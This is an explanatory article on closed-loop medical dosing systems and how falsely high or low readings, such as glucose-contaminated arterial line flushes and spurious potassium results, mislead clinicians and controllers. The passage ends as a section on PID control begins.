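# Autonomous medical systems and anomalous test results in dosing decisions

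## How automated treatment works and how its readings go wrong

An autonomous medical system takes measurements from a patient, calculates a change in treatment and makes the change without waiting for a clinician. Insulin pumps with a glucose sensor do this every few minutes. Implanted defibrillators do it when the heart's rhythm becomes dangerous, and other machines adjust oxygen, anaesthetic gas or the drugs that maintain blood pressure. Measurements are sometimes wrong, and a wrong measurement can lead to the wrong treatment. Doctors and nurses get wrong numbers too, but they can look at the patient, question the result and send a second sample. A machine has only the inputs and checks that its designers gave it. Whether that makes the machine more dangerous depends partly on how often clinicians catch false results, and the evidence on that is mixed.

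Potassium is a simple example. Blood plasma normally contains 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles of it per litre (mmol/L). A level far above that can disturb the heart's rhythm, so clinicians treat it quickly, often with insulin and glucose, which move potassium from the blood into cells. *Spurious Hyperkalemia Without Hemolysis* (Umińska, Wieczorek-Breitzke and Ćwiklińska, 2026) describes a 63-year-old man whose result was 6.4 mmol/L, which did not fit his condition. A new sample the next day measured 1.3 mmol/L lower. The first tube had been refrigerated for a long time because of hot weather, and this probably caused the high reading.

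Suppose the first result had gone straight to software with authority to treat. The software would have responded to the reading of 6.4 with insulin and glucose, and the man's potassium, which was never dangerously high, would have begun to fall. *Severe Hyperkalemia With a Normal Electrocardiogram* (2026), a case report on another falsely high potassium reading, warns that treating the false value can produce a truly low one.

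### The parts of a closed loop

A closed-loop system measures the patient, computes a dose, delivers it and then measures again. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, divides the device into a sensor, a control algorithm (the controller) and an actuator, which delivers the treatment (an infusion pump, for example). The patient completes the loop because the drug changes the patient's condition, which alters the next reading and therefore the next dose.

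For example, a clinician treating a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed because of a severe infection might set a target of 65 mmHg for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat. If the sensor reads 58, the controller calculates a shortfall of 7 and raises the rate at which a pump delivers norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening blood vessels). *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) puts the lag between a change in the norepinephrine rate and its effect at three to five minutes. During that time, the controller repeats the calculation with each new reading.

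The controller works with the sensor's reading, not the pressure itself. Even when a sensor works perfectly, its reading is sometimes a stand-in for the quantity that matters. FDA gives the example of newborns on oxygen. Their arterial oxygen saturation is what matters, but continuous blood gas tests may be impossible, so the device relies on a pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin and estimates saturation from the light that comes out the other side.

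The guidance also notes that a sensor accurate enough for a stand-alone monitor may not be accurate enough for a loop. It says manufacturers should identify where a device departs from ordinary care, for instance where it will use a single variable but clinicians would decide from a full assessment of the patient. If experienced clinicians are better than the machine at spotting a false reading, it is mostly because they have more information about the patient.

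### Three degrees of autonomy

Only some systems of this kind act alone. In *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022) reviewed ten systems for giving intravenous fluid and distinguished between decision support, "provider-in-loop" systems and full closed loops.

Decision support only advises. Acumen Assisted Fluid Management, for example, suggests when to give fluid during surgery, and the anaesthetist decides whether to give it. A provider-in-loop system can do everything itself but waits for someone to approve. Semi-automatic defibrillators on station walls work this way. They analyse the heart rhythm and charge themselves, but a bystander presses the button. The mealtime dose calculators in insulin pumps are also provider-in-loop systems. Full closed loops act alone. In 2026 they include automated insulin delivery between meals, implanted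 defibrillators, some ventilators and anaesthesia machines and, since this year, software that renews certain prescriptions. The blood pressure loops that Felippe and colleagues review are still used mostly in clinical studies.

The algorithm can be virtually the same at all three degrees of autonomy. Avital and colleagues note that a manufacturer can turn an adviser into an autonomous system by connecting a sensor and a pump, or by dropping the approval step. Acumen developed in the opposite direction, since its designers first conceived it as a full closed loop. A false reading can therefore lead to the same computed dose at any degree of autonomy, but the degree affects whether anyone has the chance to refuse that dose.

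But confirmation by a clinician, as Felippe and colleagues point out, brings back the reaction time and workload that automation was supposed to remove. None of the ten fluid systems acted entirely alone, since clinicians set each controller's target.

### What "sampling error" means

People use the phrase "sampling error" for at least three problems, and the remedies have little in common.

In a hospital laboratory, a wrong reading usually comes from a badly taken specimen, such as a clotted tube, blood from the wrong arm, or a tube with the wrong name on the label. This is called pre-analytical error because it happens before the laboratory measures anything. Careful measurement can't correct it, so someone has to take another specimen.

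An engineer is more likely to mean noise. Two measurements of the same steady blood pressure, taken a second apart, will differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the patient. Repeating the measurement does help with noise, because the average of many readings is usually closer to the true value than a single reading.

In statistics, sampling error is the chance that a sample misrepresents its source. When an arm cuff measures blood pressure once a minute, every reading may be exact, yet the pressure can drop and recover between readings without being recorded. The only way to reduce this error is to measure more often. Felippe and colleagues list this sampling error as the main weakness of cuff-based loops, and note that average performance figures can look acceptable while short episodes of low pressure go undetected.

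### False, unusual and stale readings

A false reading is a value that does not reflect the patient's actual state, whatever the cause. An anomalous reading is one that does not fit what else is known about the patient. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from the difference between them.

A potassium reading of 6.4 mmol/L in a man who seems well is anomalous. It may be false, but it may also be the first sign of failing kidneys, and ignoring it could then kill him. A system that discards every anomalous reading will therefore sometimes discard a correct warning of a dangerous condition.

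The opposite error, a falsely normal result, is worse because nothing looks wrong. *Pseudonormokalemia case report* (2024) describes this problem with potassium. If a patient's true level is dangerously low, and blood cells in the tube leak enough potassium to raise the result to 4.0, the result is well within the normal range. Doctors naturally focus on results outside the range, as the case report notes, and an automatic range check flags only those results, so neither would react to this one.

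When a sensor drops out, a controller may keep using the last value it received, a stale reading that was accurate when taken. Felippe and colleagues consider this acceptable for very short gaps but hazardous for long ones, because the held value makes the loop look stable even when the patient's actual pressure is changing.

### Where false readings come from

Infusion fluid can contaminate a blood sample when someone draws the blood close to a running drip or from a line that still holds fluid. Whatever the fluid is rich in then reads too high, and everything else reads too low because the fluid has diluted it. Plain saline lowers the measured haemoglobin, so the patient appears to have bled. If an arterial line contains glucose solution, the patient's blood sugar can look high when it may be dangerously low.

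Haemolysis, the bursting of red cells, raises measured potassium. The fluid inside cells contains about 140 to 150 mmol/L of potassium, some thirty times the concentration in plasma, so even a small leak affects the result. By a rough calculation, seven millilitres of cell fluid in a litre of plasma raises it by about 1 mmol/L. A narrow needle, a tourniquet left on too long or a tube shaken hard can burst red cells. White cells also leak potassium in some patients with blood disorders, who have very large numbers of unusually fragile white cells.

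Haemolysis turns plasma or serum (blood without its cells) reddish, and modern analysers measure this colour. In whole blood, the intact cells hide it. *Improved potassium reliability in whole blood through hemolysis detection* (2025), a test of a blood gas analyser with a built-in haemolysis detector, treats hidden haemolysis as a serious hazard for potassium results. This is a problem for automation because the analysers that accept whole blood give the fastest results.

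If blood is taken from the wrong patient, the result can be wrong by any amount in either direction, even when the analyser measures the sample correctly. *Near Miss* (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, 2026), a chapter in the annual report of the UK's transfusion safety scheme, describes a blood count that showed pancytopenia, a shortage of every type of blood cell, in a patient whose earlier counts had not shown it. A repeat sample confirmed the mistake. The request form had the wrong bed number, and a member of staff had taken blood from the person in that bed.

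Interference occurs when a drug or other substance makes a sensor or assay give a wrong reading. The reading can be falsely high or low, depending on the chemistry. Methylene blue, a dye that doctors inject to treat certain blood disorders, absorbs the same red light that a pulse oximeter uses, so the oximeter shows a fall in oxygen that has not happened. A loop controlling oxygen would then give more. Some glucose sensors read falsely high after a patient takes paracetamol.

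An artefact is a brief disturbance in a signal that does not come from the physiology being measured. Movement is the usual cause, and the false value can be higher or lower than the true one. In an early trial of automatic blood pressure control, which Felippe and colleagues summarise, staff had to interrupt the system in 7 of 60 patients because monitoring failed, mostly when shivering disturbed the arm cuff. Electrical surgical knives also disturb the brain-wave signals that guide automated anaesthesia.

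Drift is an error that builds up gradually, so the signal still looks smooth. It can happen when a sensor's calibration shifts or the body around the sensor changes. Finger cuffs, which estimate arterial pressure continuously from a small inflatable ring, can become biased as the vessels in the hand tighten. The readings may be too high or too low, but the error stays in the same direction. If the cuff gradually comes to read low, a controller using a drug to raise blood pressure will give more than the patient needs.

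Delay distorts both laboratory results and the readings in a control loop. Cells in a sample tube keep using up glucose for a while, so the glucose result falls. In the cold they also lose potassium, so the potassium result rises, which is probably what happened to the man with the refrigerated sample. In a loop that controls blood pressure, a late reading is too high while the pressure is falling and too low while it is rising. Felippe and colleagues estimate that the total lag from a change in pressure to the effect of the drug is two to four minutes for loops with an arm cuff, and 10 to 30 seconds for the best systems with a catheter in the artery.

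### How often it happens

Laboratories record the specimens they reject, so figures on rejection are plentiful. *Partitioning All-Cause Pre-Analytical Laboratory Rejections* (Arain, Alhawil and colleagues, 2026) examined 905,018 test orders at a general hospital in Saudi Arabia from July 2023 to August 2025. The laboratory had rejected 3.92% of them, or 2.21% after excluding rejections for reasons that would have applied even to a perfect specimen. Clotted samples made up 0.578% of all orders, haemolysed samples 0.508%, and contaminated samples, outside microbiology, 0.037%, or about one order in 2,700. Urgent orders had a lower rejection rate than routine ones (1.25% against 2.51%), which is mildly reassuring for any system that has to act quickly.

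Other hospitals report very different numbers. *Evaluation of pre-analytical specimen rejection using Six Sigma metrics* gives a rejection rate of 0.107% for one Chinese laboratory between 2021 and 2023, and clotting caused about two thirds of the rejections. *Performance Analysis of Clinical Chemistry Laboratory Using Sigma Metrics* found that 1.4% of samples at a referral hospital in Dessie, Ethiopia, were haemolysed, 1.6% wrongly labelled and 1.2% delayed in 2024. *Frequency and Associated Factors of Clotted and Hemolyzed Samples*, by Malkamu, Yemata and colleagues, recorded clotting in 35.6% of samples and haemolysis in 11.5% in the hospitals of South Gonder, also in Ethiopia, in 2023.

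I would be wary of using that spread to rank laboratories by skill, because they differ in what they count and how hard they look, and a low rejection rate can mean good specimens or poor detection. More important, a rejected specimen never produces a reading. A machine that doses on laboratory results is exposed only to the errors that laboratories miss, and rejection rates are a poor guide to how many they miss.

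Mislabelled blood is harder to count because the specimen looks normal. Transfusion laboratories have the best figures, since they can compare a new sample with the blood group on file. The National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion's *2022 Audit of Blood Sample Collection & Labelling* (2022) found 92 tubes with the wrong patient's blood among 528,935 transfusion samples at UK hospitals in October 2022, about one in 5,750. Laboratories rejected another 4.4% of samples for labelling faults. Nobody routinely counts wrong-patient samples for other blood tests, but the auditors thought they were probably more common. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (2025) cites an estimate of one in 1,000 samples and describes even that as too low.

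Rosa and colleagues count 992 wrong-patient samples that UK hospitals reported in 2025 and caught before any harm. This is the most in any year, though better reporting could account for part of the rise. In 394 cases the main cause was a failure to identify the patient properly, and in 335 someone had labelled the tube away from the bedside. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (2020) cites an observational study in which staff taking blood did not follow the identification guidelines in up to 16% of cases.

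Laboratories caught most of the 992 during testing or when they authorised the results. Another 49 were found only after testing, often because a clinician reviewed the results. The laboratory had missed those because the two patients shared a blood group or it had no earlier sample for comparison.

Printing labels at the bedside may not prevent wrong-patient samples. In the 2022 audit, four fully electronic sites reported 11 such samples among 17,601, while 21 fully manual sites reported 4 among 37,071. One electronic site accounted for 6 of the 11, and the auditors rightly drew no conclusion from so few hospitals.

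### Why persistent errors are worse than noise

A loop works well despite random noise. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, ran 10,000 simulations of a controller that adjusted a drug to hold blood pressure at a target. At every step they added random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 mmHg. After 294 simulated seconds, 95% of the runs were within 5 mmHg of the target. The noise raised the dose at some steps and lowered it at others, and these changes largely cancelled out.

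A persistent error never cancels. Suppose the pressure transducer on an arterial line slips 10 centimetres below the level of the heart. The weight of the fluid in the tubing then adds about 7 mmHg to every reading. Write *p* for the true pressure, *b* for the constant error and *T* for the target. The controller receives *p* + *b*. Controllers of the type that Sriram and colleagues used contain a term that accumulates the remaining error over time, so the dose keeps changing until the reading equals the target:

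*p* + *b* = *T*, and therefore *p* = *T* − *b*.

If the target is 65 and the pressure reading is 7 too high, the loop settles at a true pressure of 58 while the screen shows 65. A better controller would hold the pressure steadier at 58 but would not correct the error.

Averaging fails for a related reason. If *n* readings have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. Nine readings with a spread of 3 mmHg give an average with a spread of 1. But if the errors have a correlation ρ with one another, the formula becomes

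σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

At a correlation of 0.5, the same nine readings give a spread of about 2.2, and taking more readings cannot bring it below 2.1.

Correlated errors also make it less reliable to check one measurement against another. In the bed-number case, staff had sent tubes from the same visit to three laboratories. All the tubes were suspect for the same reason, so agreement between the results would not have confirmed them. The patient's earlier blood counts were useful because they did not share the error.

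Noise can still cause harm. A controller that reacts to the speed of a change can treat a random dip as a real fall and give too large a dose in response, and a simple on–off controller may switch back and forth around its target. But these faults tend to show up as swings in the dose, whereas a steady bias can leave both the dose and the reading looking stable.

The most troublesome errors are those the treatment itself causes. Vasopressors tighten blood vessels, and tightened vessels in the hand can distort a finger cuff's blood pressure reading. If the reading is falsely low, the controller gives more of the drug, which tightens the vessels further and may lower the reading again.

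## How clinicians recognise a false result, and how often they miss it

A doctor who sees a potassium of 6.4 mmol/L in a man who seems well will usually hesitate before treating it. She can check yesterday's result, the kidney tests from the same tube and a trace of the heart's electrical activity, which a truly high potassium often disturbs. She can also ask who took the blood, from which arm, and how long the tube sat before testing. Most of this judgement, which automated systems are supposed to lack, consists of comparing the probability that the result is true with the probability that it is false.

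### The odds that a result is false

When a surprising value appears, either the value is false or the patient has really changed. The odds between these explanations depend on how often each one produces a reading of that size:

P(false | reading) / P(true | reading) = P(false value of this size) / P(true change of this size).

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a falsely high potassium of this size occurs in 1 of every 1,000 samples, whether the patient is stable or has failing kidneys. If a true rise of this size occurs in 1 of 5,000 stable patients, the odds are 5 to 1 that such a result in this group is false. If a true rise occurs in 1 of 50 patients with failing kidneys, the odds are 20 to 1 that the same result is true. A device that receives only the potassium value can't determine which odds apply, because they depend on the patient's kidney function.

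Further evidence multiplies the odds that the first result was false. The multiplier is the probability of seeing that evidence if the first result was false, divided by the probability of seeing it if the first result was true. Suppose the doctor takes a second sample from the other arm and it is normal. If that would happen 95% of the time after a false result and 5% of the time after a true one (again invented figures), the multiplier is 19. For the patient with failing kidneys, odds of 20 to 1 against a false result become roughly even, so a careful doctor would take a third sample.

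If the second sample has the same fault as the first, as the tubes from the wrong bed did, the multiplier is about 1 and the odds barely change.

A clinician can't decide on treatment from the odds alone. If the odds are 5 to 1 that a potassium result is false, there is still a one in six chance that the potassium is dangerous, and taking another sample is a small burden compared with missing an emergency.

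Clinicians also cannot weigh an explanation that has not occurred to them. In *Unexpected Hypoglycemia in a Critically Ill Patient*, Bates argues that physicians tend to overlook medication errors when a patient deteriorates, because they don't give the drugs themselves. In the case he analyses, someone had flushed a patient's arterial line with insulin instead of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The patient's low glucose was real, but doctors seldom consider the kind of mistake that caused it.

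### What glucose in the flush fluid does to a reading

The best-documented test of clinicians' judgement also involves an arterial line, a thin tube placed in an artery, usually in the forearm, to monitor blood pressure continuously and draw blood. A pressurised bag of fluid, which should be 0.9% saline, keeps the tube from clotting. Bags of glucose solution look much the same, and if someone hangs one by mistake, a little glucose gets into every sample drawn through the line.

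If *f* is the fraction of the sample that is flush fluid, the analyser measures

measured = (1 − *f*) × true + *f* × flush.

A 5% glucose solution contains about 278 mmol/L, and a healthy person's blood contains between 4 and 8. Very little contamination is therefore enough to change the result completely:

| True glucose (mmol/L) | Reading with 1% flush | Reading with 3% flush | Reading with 5% flush |
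|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 15.8 |

With 5% contamination, a healthy true glucose of 6 mmol/L and a true glucose of 2 mmol/L, which can injure the brain, both look like high blood sugar. Even blood with no glucose would read 13.9 mmol/L. *Glycaemic control in critical illness*, guidance from the UK's Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine (FICM), recommends a target of 7.5 to 10 mmol/L for patients on insulin, and no dose of insulin can bring the contaminated reading down to that target.

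When insulin lowers the true value by 4, the reading falls by 3.8, so the treatment appears to be working but too weakly, and the natural response is to give more. Smaller contamination is harder to notice. At 3% contamination, the reading reaches 10 when the true value is about 1.7, and the patient's glucose then appears on the chart to have come under control.

Other results from the same sample are of limited help in recognising contamination. If a salt-free fluid makes up 5% of the sample, a sodium of 140 mmol/L will read as 133, which could easily be attributed to the illness. If the bag contains both glucose and 0.9% saline, the sodium result hardly changes.

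Contamination of 5% is high for a carefully drawn sample. Before taking blood, staff are supposed to draw off and discard the fluid in the "dead space", the tubing between the artery and the sampling port. Brennan and Turnbull (2010), in *Prevention of fatal and disabling neuroglycopaenia*, tested how well this works on a bench model, with dyed fluid in place of blood and 5% glucose as the flush. They compared three "open" systems, in which staff discard the first blood through a tap, with three "closed" systems, which draw it back past a separate sampling site. The open systems raised the sample's glucose by an average of 3 mmol/L (standard deviation 3.4), equivalent to about 1% contamination, even when the experimenters discarded up to five times the dead space. The closed systems never raised it by more than 1 mmol/L.

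Good technique reduces the error but does not eliminate it. MHRA's *Glucose solutions*, a May 2023 reminder from the UK medicines regulator, warns that discarding five times the dead space did not prevent clinically significant contamination in an open system.

### Three patients

*A cautionary case history* (Higgins, 2007) summarises a fatal case that Sinha, Jayaram and Hargreaves published in *Anaesthesia*. A woman was recovering from multiple organ failure in an intensive care unit that controlled glucose strictly. Twenty days after her operation, a routine sample from her arterial line read 24.7 mmol/L, and staff raised her insulin from 1 unit an hour to 10. Two hours later she was in a coma.

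Her doctors first suspected a stroke. Then a finger-prick test gave a glucose too low for the meter to measure. They stopped the insulin and drew another sample from the arterial line, and its glucose was 10.6. The conflict between the two results led staff to the bag of 5% glucose. Her blood glucose had been severely low for about three hours, and she died nine days later from the resulting brain damage.

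By the mixing formula, about 7% contamination would produce a reading of 24.7 if her true glucose was 6. The later reading of 10.6 would require less than 4%. The contamination evidently varied between samples. Without the finger-prick test, the fall from 24.7 to 10.6 would have looked like a good response to insulin.

Susan Warby, who was 57, went into West Suffolk Hospital in July 2018 with a perforated bowel. Her arterial line was connected to a bag of 4% glucose and 0.18% saline for about 36 hours, although staff were supposed to make several checks that would have revealed the mistake. Over two days she received insulin she did not need, and her low blood sugar caused a brain injury of uncertain severity. She died a month later. *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, by the senior coroner for Suffolk (Parsley, 2020), records the inquest's conclusion that she died of a naturally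 occurring illness, to which the unnecessary insulin contributed.

Several members of staff drew the misleading samples, all through the same fluid. Parsley heard evidence that good sampling technique would have prevented the false readings even with the wrong bag in place, but Brennan and Turnbull's bench results suggest it would not have.

The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which investigated risks to patients in England, took up the problem after Warby's inquest. Its 2022 report, *The use of an appropriate flush fluid with arterial lines*, describes a similar case. Keith, aged 66, entered intensive care in November 2020 with sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. At 16:24 his glucose was 3.5 mmol/L, which is low, and at 17:00 a doctor gave him 75 ml of 50% glucose. Around the same time, a nurse had to replace the tubing on his arterial line. She was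 rushing and picked up a bag of 10% glucose that someone had left beside the new tubing, then connected it as the flush.

The next reading, at 17:25, was 19.9. The following four were 11.1, 10.2, 14.4 and 15.1. Staff began insulin at about 02:00, and the readings fell to 6.0 and then 7.0, which both looked healthy. At 09:00 the day nurse inspected the equipment around the bed and found the glucose bag. Keith's glucose measured 0.7 mmol/L with saline back in the line.

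The 6.0 and 7.0 were probably the most misleading readings of the night, because they hid the danger and allowed staff to test less often. A 10% solution is twice as strong as the one in the table, so 1% contamination adds about 5.5 mmol/L and makes a true 1.4 read as 6.9. Once readings were between 4 and 7, the unit's protocol allowed staff to test every two hours instead of every hour.

Keith survived the episode, and a brain scan that day showed no damage from it. He later died of COVID-19 in the same hospital.

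### Why experienced staff believed the readings

A rise from 3.5 to 19.9 in an hour should raise suspicion, and staff told HSIB that in hindsight it was "a big jump". At the time there were two good explanations: Keith had just received concentrated glucose, and sepsis often raises blood sugar. Two members of staff later said that high glucose would be unusual in someone with his liver problems. But HSIB found no indication that staff had seriously considered a contaminated sample, because they were so used to seeing high glucose in septic patients.

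Their initial trust was reasonable. Suppose that one in five patients like Keith truly has a glucose this high, and that one line in 5,000 has the wrong bag attached (both figures are invented). The odds are then 1,000 to 1 in favour of a true reading. A clinician who believes the first high result will almost always be right, and investigating every such result for contamination would waste a great deal of effort.

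Staff also had good reason to trust the arterial line over a finger-prick. *Performance evaluation of three i‐SENS glucometers using arterial blood samples* cites a systematic review in which arterial samples gave significantly more accurate results than finger-prick samples in critically ill patients. For that reason, Keith's unit rarely used finger-prick tests, so staff did not have the comparison that would have exposed the error.

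Later evidence should have changed the clinicians' minds, but it did not. At 07:21 a nurse tested blood from a new dialysis line, so the sample had not passed through the contaminated tubing. She and the doctor wanted to know whether the line was in a vein, so she read out the oxygen level. The same printout showed a very low glucose, apparently the 1.4 in HSIB's table of Keith's results, but neither of them registered it. The doctor had probably been awake for almost 24 hours.

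The printout did not emphasise dangerously low values. The unit's computer highlighted abnormal results in yellow, but critically ill patients have so many that staff described "a sea of yellow". A clinician may have far more information than a controller and still fail to use a critical result.

Equipment checks were also unreliable. At 22:00 the night nurse wrongly recorded that the flush fluid was saline. The pressure bag around it was opaque on one side, new patients were arriving and no other nurse was free to help. Nobody had worked out the mistake from the glucose readings by the time the same kind of check found it the next morning, after about sixteen hours.

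Staff could learn little from Keith's appearance, whereas seeing that a patient looks well helps greatly in recognising a false potassium result. Keith was already desperately ill and had a breathing tube from that evening. He could not tell staff if he felt faint or confused, and any deterioration had several other plausible causes. In Sinha's case, coma was the first sign that anyone acted on, and even that looked like a stroke.

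### How often staff find the cause

Individual cases can't show how often clinicians miss a false result, because investigators choose cases in which something went wrong. A nurse who notices the glucose bag before anyone draws blood may leave no record.

Patel and colleagues (2020), in *The glucose error in arterial sampling*, directly measured how often staff detected this kind of error. Their hospital had already trained its staff after a similar near miss. They gave 20 staff a simulated patient whose high glucose did not respond to insulin, with a flush bag containing 5% glucose and 0.9% saline. Two identified the bag as the cause. The other 18 chose to increase the insulin to levels that would probably have risked killing a real patient.

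With only twenty participants, the 95% confidence interval around that 10% runs from about 1% to 32%, so the experiment can't establish whether the detection rate is very poor or just poor. It also took place at a single hospital, and people may behave differently with a simulated patient. On the other hand, the training should have made these staff more likely than most to think of the flush bag. They also had a strong clue, because the glucose stayed high despite rising doses of insulin, as the mixing formula predicts. HSIB also notes the study's finding that even a transparent pressure bag may not draw attention to the label.

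Incident reports show that the mistake keeps happening, but not how often staff catch it. HSIB found 447 reports of a wrong flush fluid in adults in England and Wales between September 2016 and August 2021, some involving fluids other than glucose. Two professional bodies surveyed their members, and 101 of the 138 who replied had experienced or heard of such an incident, though people who knew of one may have been more likely to reply.

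Repeated warnings have not solved the problem. In 2008 the National Patient Safety Agency, then responsible for safety alerts in the health service, reported 84 incidents in which staff attached the wrong infusion to an arterial line, two of them fatal. Gupta and Cook (2013), in *Accidental hypoglycaemia caused by an arterial flush drug error*, describe a patient who developed severe low blood sugar in a hospital that had already made the changes the agency recommended.

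The Association of Anaesthetists' 2014 guideline, *Arterial line blood sampling; preventing hypoglycaemic brain injury*, is more demanding. According to HSIB, it recommends reviewing both the patient and the equipment whenever glucose is unexpectedly high, and a medical review before anyone starts insulin based on an arterial-line sample. The advice is sound, but it depends on someone finding the value unexpected. In Keith's case, a nurse did speak to a doctor before the insulin began, and the doctor agreed to it.

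Clinicians noticed that the potassium from the refrigerated tube did not fit the patient, and they have caught some wrong-patient blood samples that laboratories had let through. The miss rate of nine in ten therefore can't be generalised to all false results. Glucose contamination in intensive care is particularly hard to recognise because truly high values are common, the patient can't describe symptoms and every sample from the line has the same fault.

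### What a fair comparison with a machine requires

None of this means a controller would be safer. A controller that received only the glucose readings from Keith's arterial line would have behaved much like Patel's 18 participants, raising the insulin for as long as the reading stayed above target. It might have acted sooner than the staff did, because the unit's protocol called for insulin after two consecutive readings above 8 mmol/L, which Keith had by 18:34. The staff waited for five such readings and more than seven hours, but software following the protocol exactly would have started insulin that evening.

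Waiting to see whether the abnormal value persisted, the usual safeguard, would not have helped much either. Under the intensive care faculty's guidance, clinicians give insulin only when glucose stays above 10 mmol/L for more than six hours. That protects a patient from a single bad sample, but Keith's false readings had continued for more than six hours by midnight.

Still, a controller should be compared with how often real clinicians, with their actual workload and equipment, detect the same error. An ideal expert who always suspects the flush bag is a poor benchmark, since 18 of 20 trained staff did not suspect it. The detection rate has to be measured separately for each kind of error, because clinicians' success in spotting a strange potassium result is weak evidence that they will spot contaminated glucose.

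Patel's experiment supplies only half of such a benchmark, because it counted how many people recognised a false high reading but did not test whether they would treat a true one. Someone who distrusted every high glucose reading would have scored perfectly, then left patients with dangerously high blood sugar untreated. A fair trial would mix true and false readings, give clinicians and controllers the same cases, and count both insulin wrongly given and insulin wrongly withheld. It should also record what information each had, since a clinician can order a finger-prick test and a controller may be unable to.

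Studies can also test either individuals or teams. If five people each had an independent 10% chance of spotting the wrong bag, the chance that at least one would spot it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In practice, colleagues see the same chart and pass on the same explanation at handover, so their chances are not independent and the real figure could be much lower. It could be lower still for clinicians who supervise a machine, because of automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system's output without checking it.

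A controller could beat the human detection rate and still be unsafe. If it detected three in ten contaminated lines, it would do better than Patel's participants but would still give unnecessary insulin to the other seven patients.

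## How a controller turns a reading into a dose

Two controllers can respond to the same false reading with very different doses, because they use different arithmetic to convert readings into doses. One may give a little extra drug for a minute, while the other may still be overdosing the patient several minutes after the reading has returned to normal. Drugs that raise blood pressure are a good example, because researchers have tried most of the common kinds of controller with them.

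Many of the trials took place during caesarean sections. Spinal anaesthesia numbs the lower body but also relaxes the blood vessels, so blood pressure often falls within minutes. A common treatment is phenylephrine, a vasopressor given to keep systolic pressure (the peak at each heartbeat) close to the woman's baseline. The controller's design determines what happens to her if one reading is false, every reading is too low by the same amount, or the readings stop.

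### On–off control

The simplest controller works like a thermostat. *Closed-loop feedback computer-controlled infusion of phenylephrine for maintaining blood pressure* (2007) describes a system that delivered 100 micrograms of phenylephrine a minute whenever systolic pressure was at or below baseline, and stopped whenever it was above.

With this rule, an error of any size changes the dose only if it puts the reading on the wrong side of the baseline. If the woman's true pressure is 125, a false reading of 119 and a false reading of 60 both start the pump at its full rate. With a cuff that measures once a minute, she receives about 100 micrograms she doesn't need before the next reading stops the pump. If every reading is 15 mmHg too low, the pump keeps switching on until her true pressure passes 135, so her pressure hovers around that level instead of 120.

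When the cuff fails, the program has no new reading to compare with the baseline. Unless its designers planned for this, the pump stays in its last state, which may be fully on. The 2007 system never had to run unattended in this condition, because staff interrupted it in the seven patients whose monitoring failed.

The trial's main result, that 94.6% of systolic readings were within 20% of baseline, probably leaves out those seven patients, in whom the measurements were worst. The published analysis covers 53 patients, seven fewer than the total of 60 given by Felippe and colleagues.

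On–off control also makes the pressure swing. Phenylephrine takes a minute or more to act, so some of the drug is still taking effect after the pump stops. A deadband reduces the repeated switching that noise causes near the baseline, but it also makes control looser. With a deadband, the pump might start below 115 and stop only above 125.

### Proportional control

A proportional controller changes the dose according to the size of the error. Felippe and colleagues give the rule that later caesarean trials used:

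rate = (10 − error%) × 3 mL/h, limited to between 0 and 60 mL/h,

where error% = 100 × (reading − baseline) / baseline. A reading below baseline makes the error negative, which raises the rate. For a baseline of 120 mmHg, the rule gives:

| Reading (mmHg) | Error | Pump rate (mL/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 or more | +10% or more | 0 |
| 126 | +5% | 15 |
| 120 | 0 | 30 |
| 114 | −5% | 45 |
| 108 or less | −10% or less | 60 |

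Suppose the true pressure is 120 and the cuff reads 108 once. The rate doubles from 30 to 60 mL/h. At the concentration the trials used, 60 mL/h is 100 micrograms a minute, so the woman gets 50 micrograms too much in one minute. A single false reading of 60 would do no more harm than the false 108, because 60 mL/h is the pump's cap. But the cap limits only the dose per minute, so if the reading stays at 60, the pump runs at 60 mL/h until someone intervenes.

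Some versions of the program also stopped the drug whenever the heart rate fell below 50 beats a minute. Phenylephrine tends to slow the heart by reflex as it raises the pressure, so this rule offers some protection against a falsely low pressure reading. If the true pressure is too high, the heart rate may fall below 50 and the program will stop the drug even though the cuff reads low.

With a proportional controller, a lasting bias in the cuff's readings shifts the true pressure by less than the bias itself. Suppose the woman's pressure would be 90 mmHg without the drug, and each additional mL/h raises it by 1 mmHg (an invented figure). With an accurate cuff, the loop settles at 120 mmHg with the pump at 30 mL/h. If the cuff reads 12 mmHg too low, the loop settles with the cuff showing 117 and the pump running at about 39 mL/h, and her true pressure is about 129, or 9 mmHg too high.

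The same property makes the controller less accurate when the cuff reads correctly. If her untreated pressure were 75 instead of 90, her pressure would settle near 116, because the pump runs faster than 30 mL/h only while the reading is below baseline.

During a dropout, a continuous infusion keeps running at a rate based on an old reading. This also happens briefly when the cuff works, because it takes time to inflate and deflate. Ngan Kee, Tam and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-loop feedback computer-controlled phenylephrine for maintenance of blood pressure during spinal anesthesia*, randomised 214 women to a continuous infusion or to boluses, in which the computer rapidly injected a minute's worth of drug after each measurement. The median absolute error, the typical percentage distance of a patient's readings from the target in either direction, was 4.38% with boluses and 5.39% with the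 infusion. The infusion group also received more phenylephrine, which the researchers related to the time the cuff took to finish measuring.

The difference was small and had no effect on clinical outcomes. But boluses have an advantage if the cuff fails altogether. A system that can inject only after a completed measurement stops giving the drug when the readings stop, and the danger is then that the patient gets too little.

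### PID control

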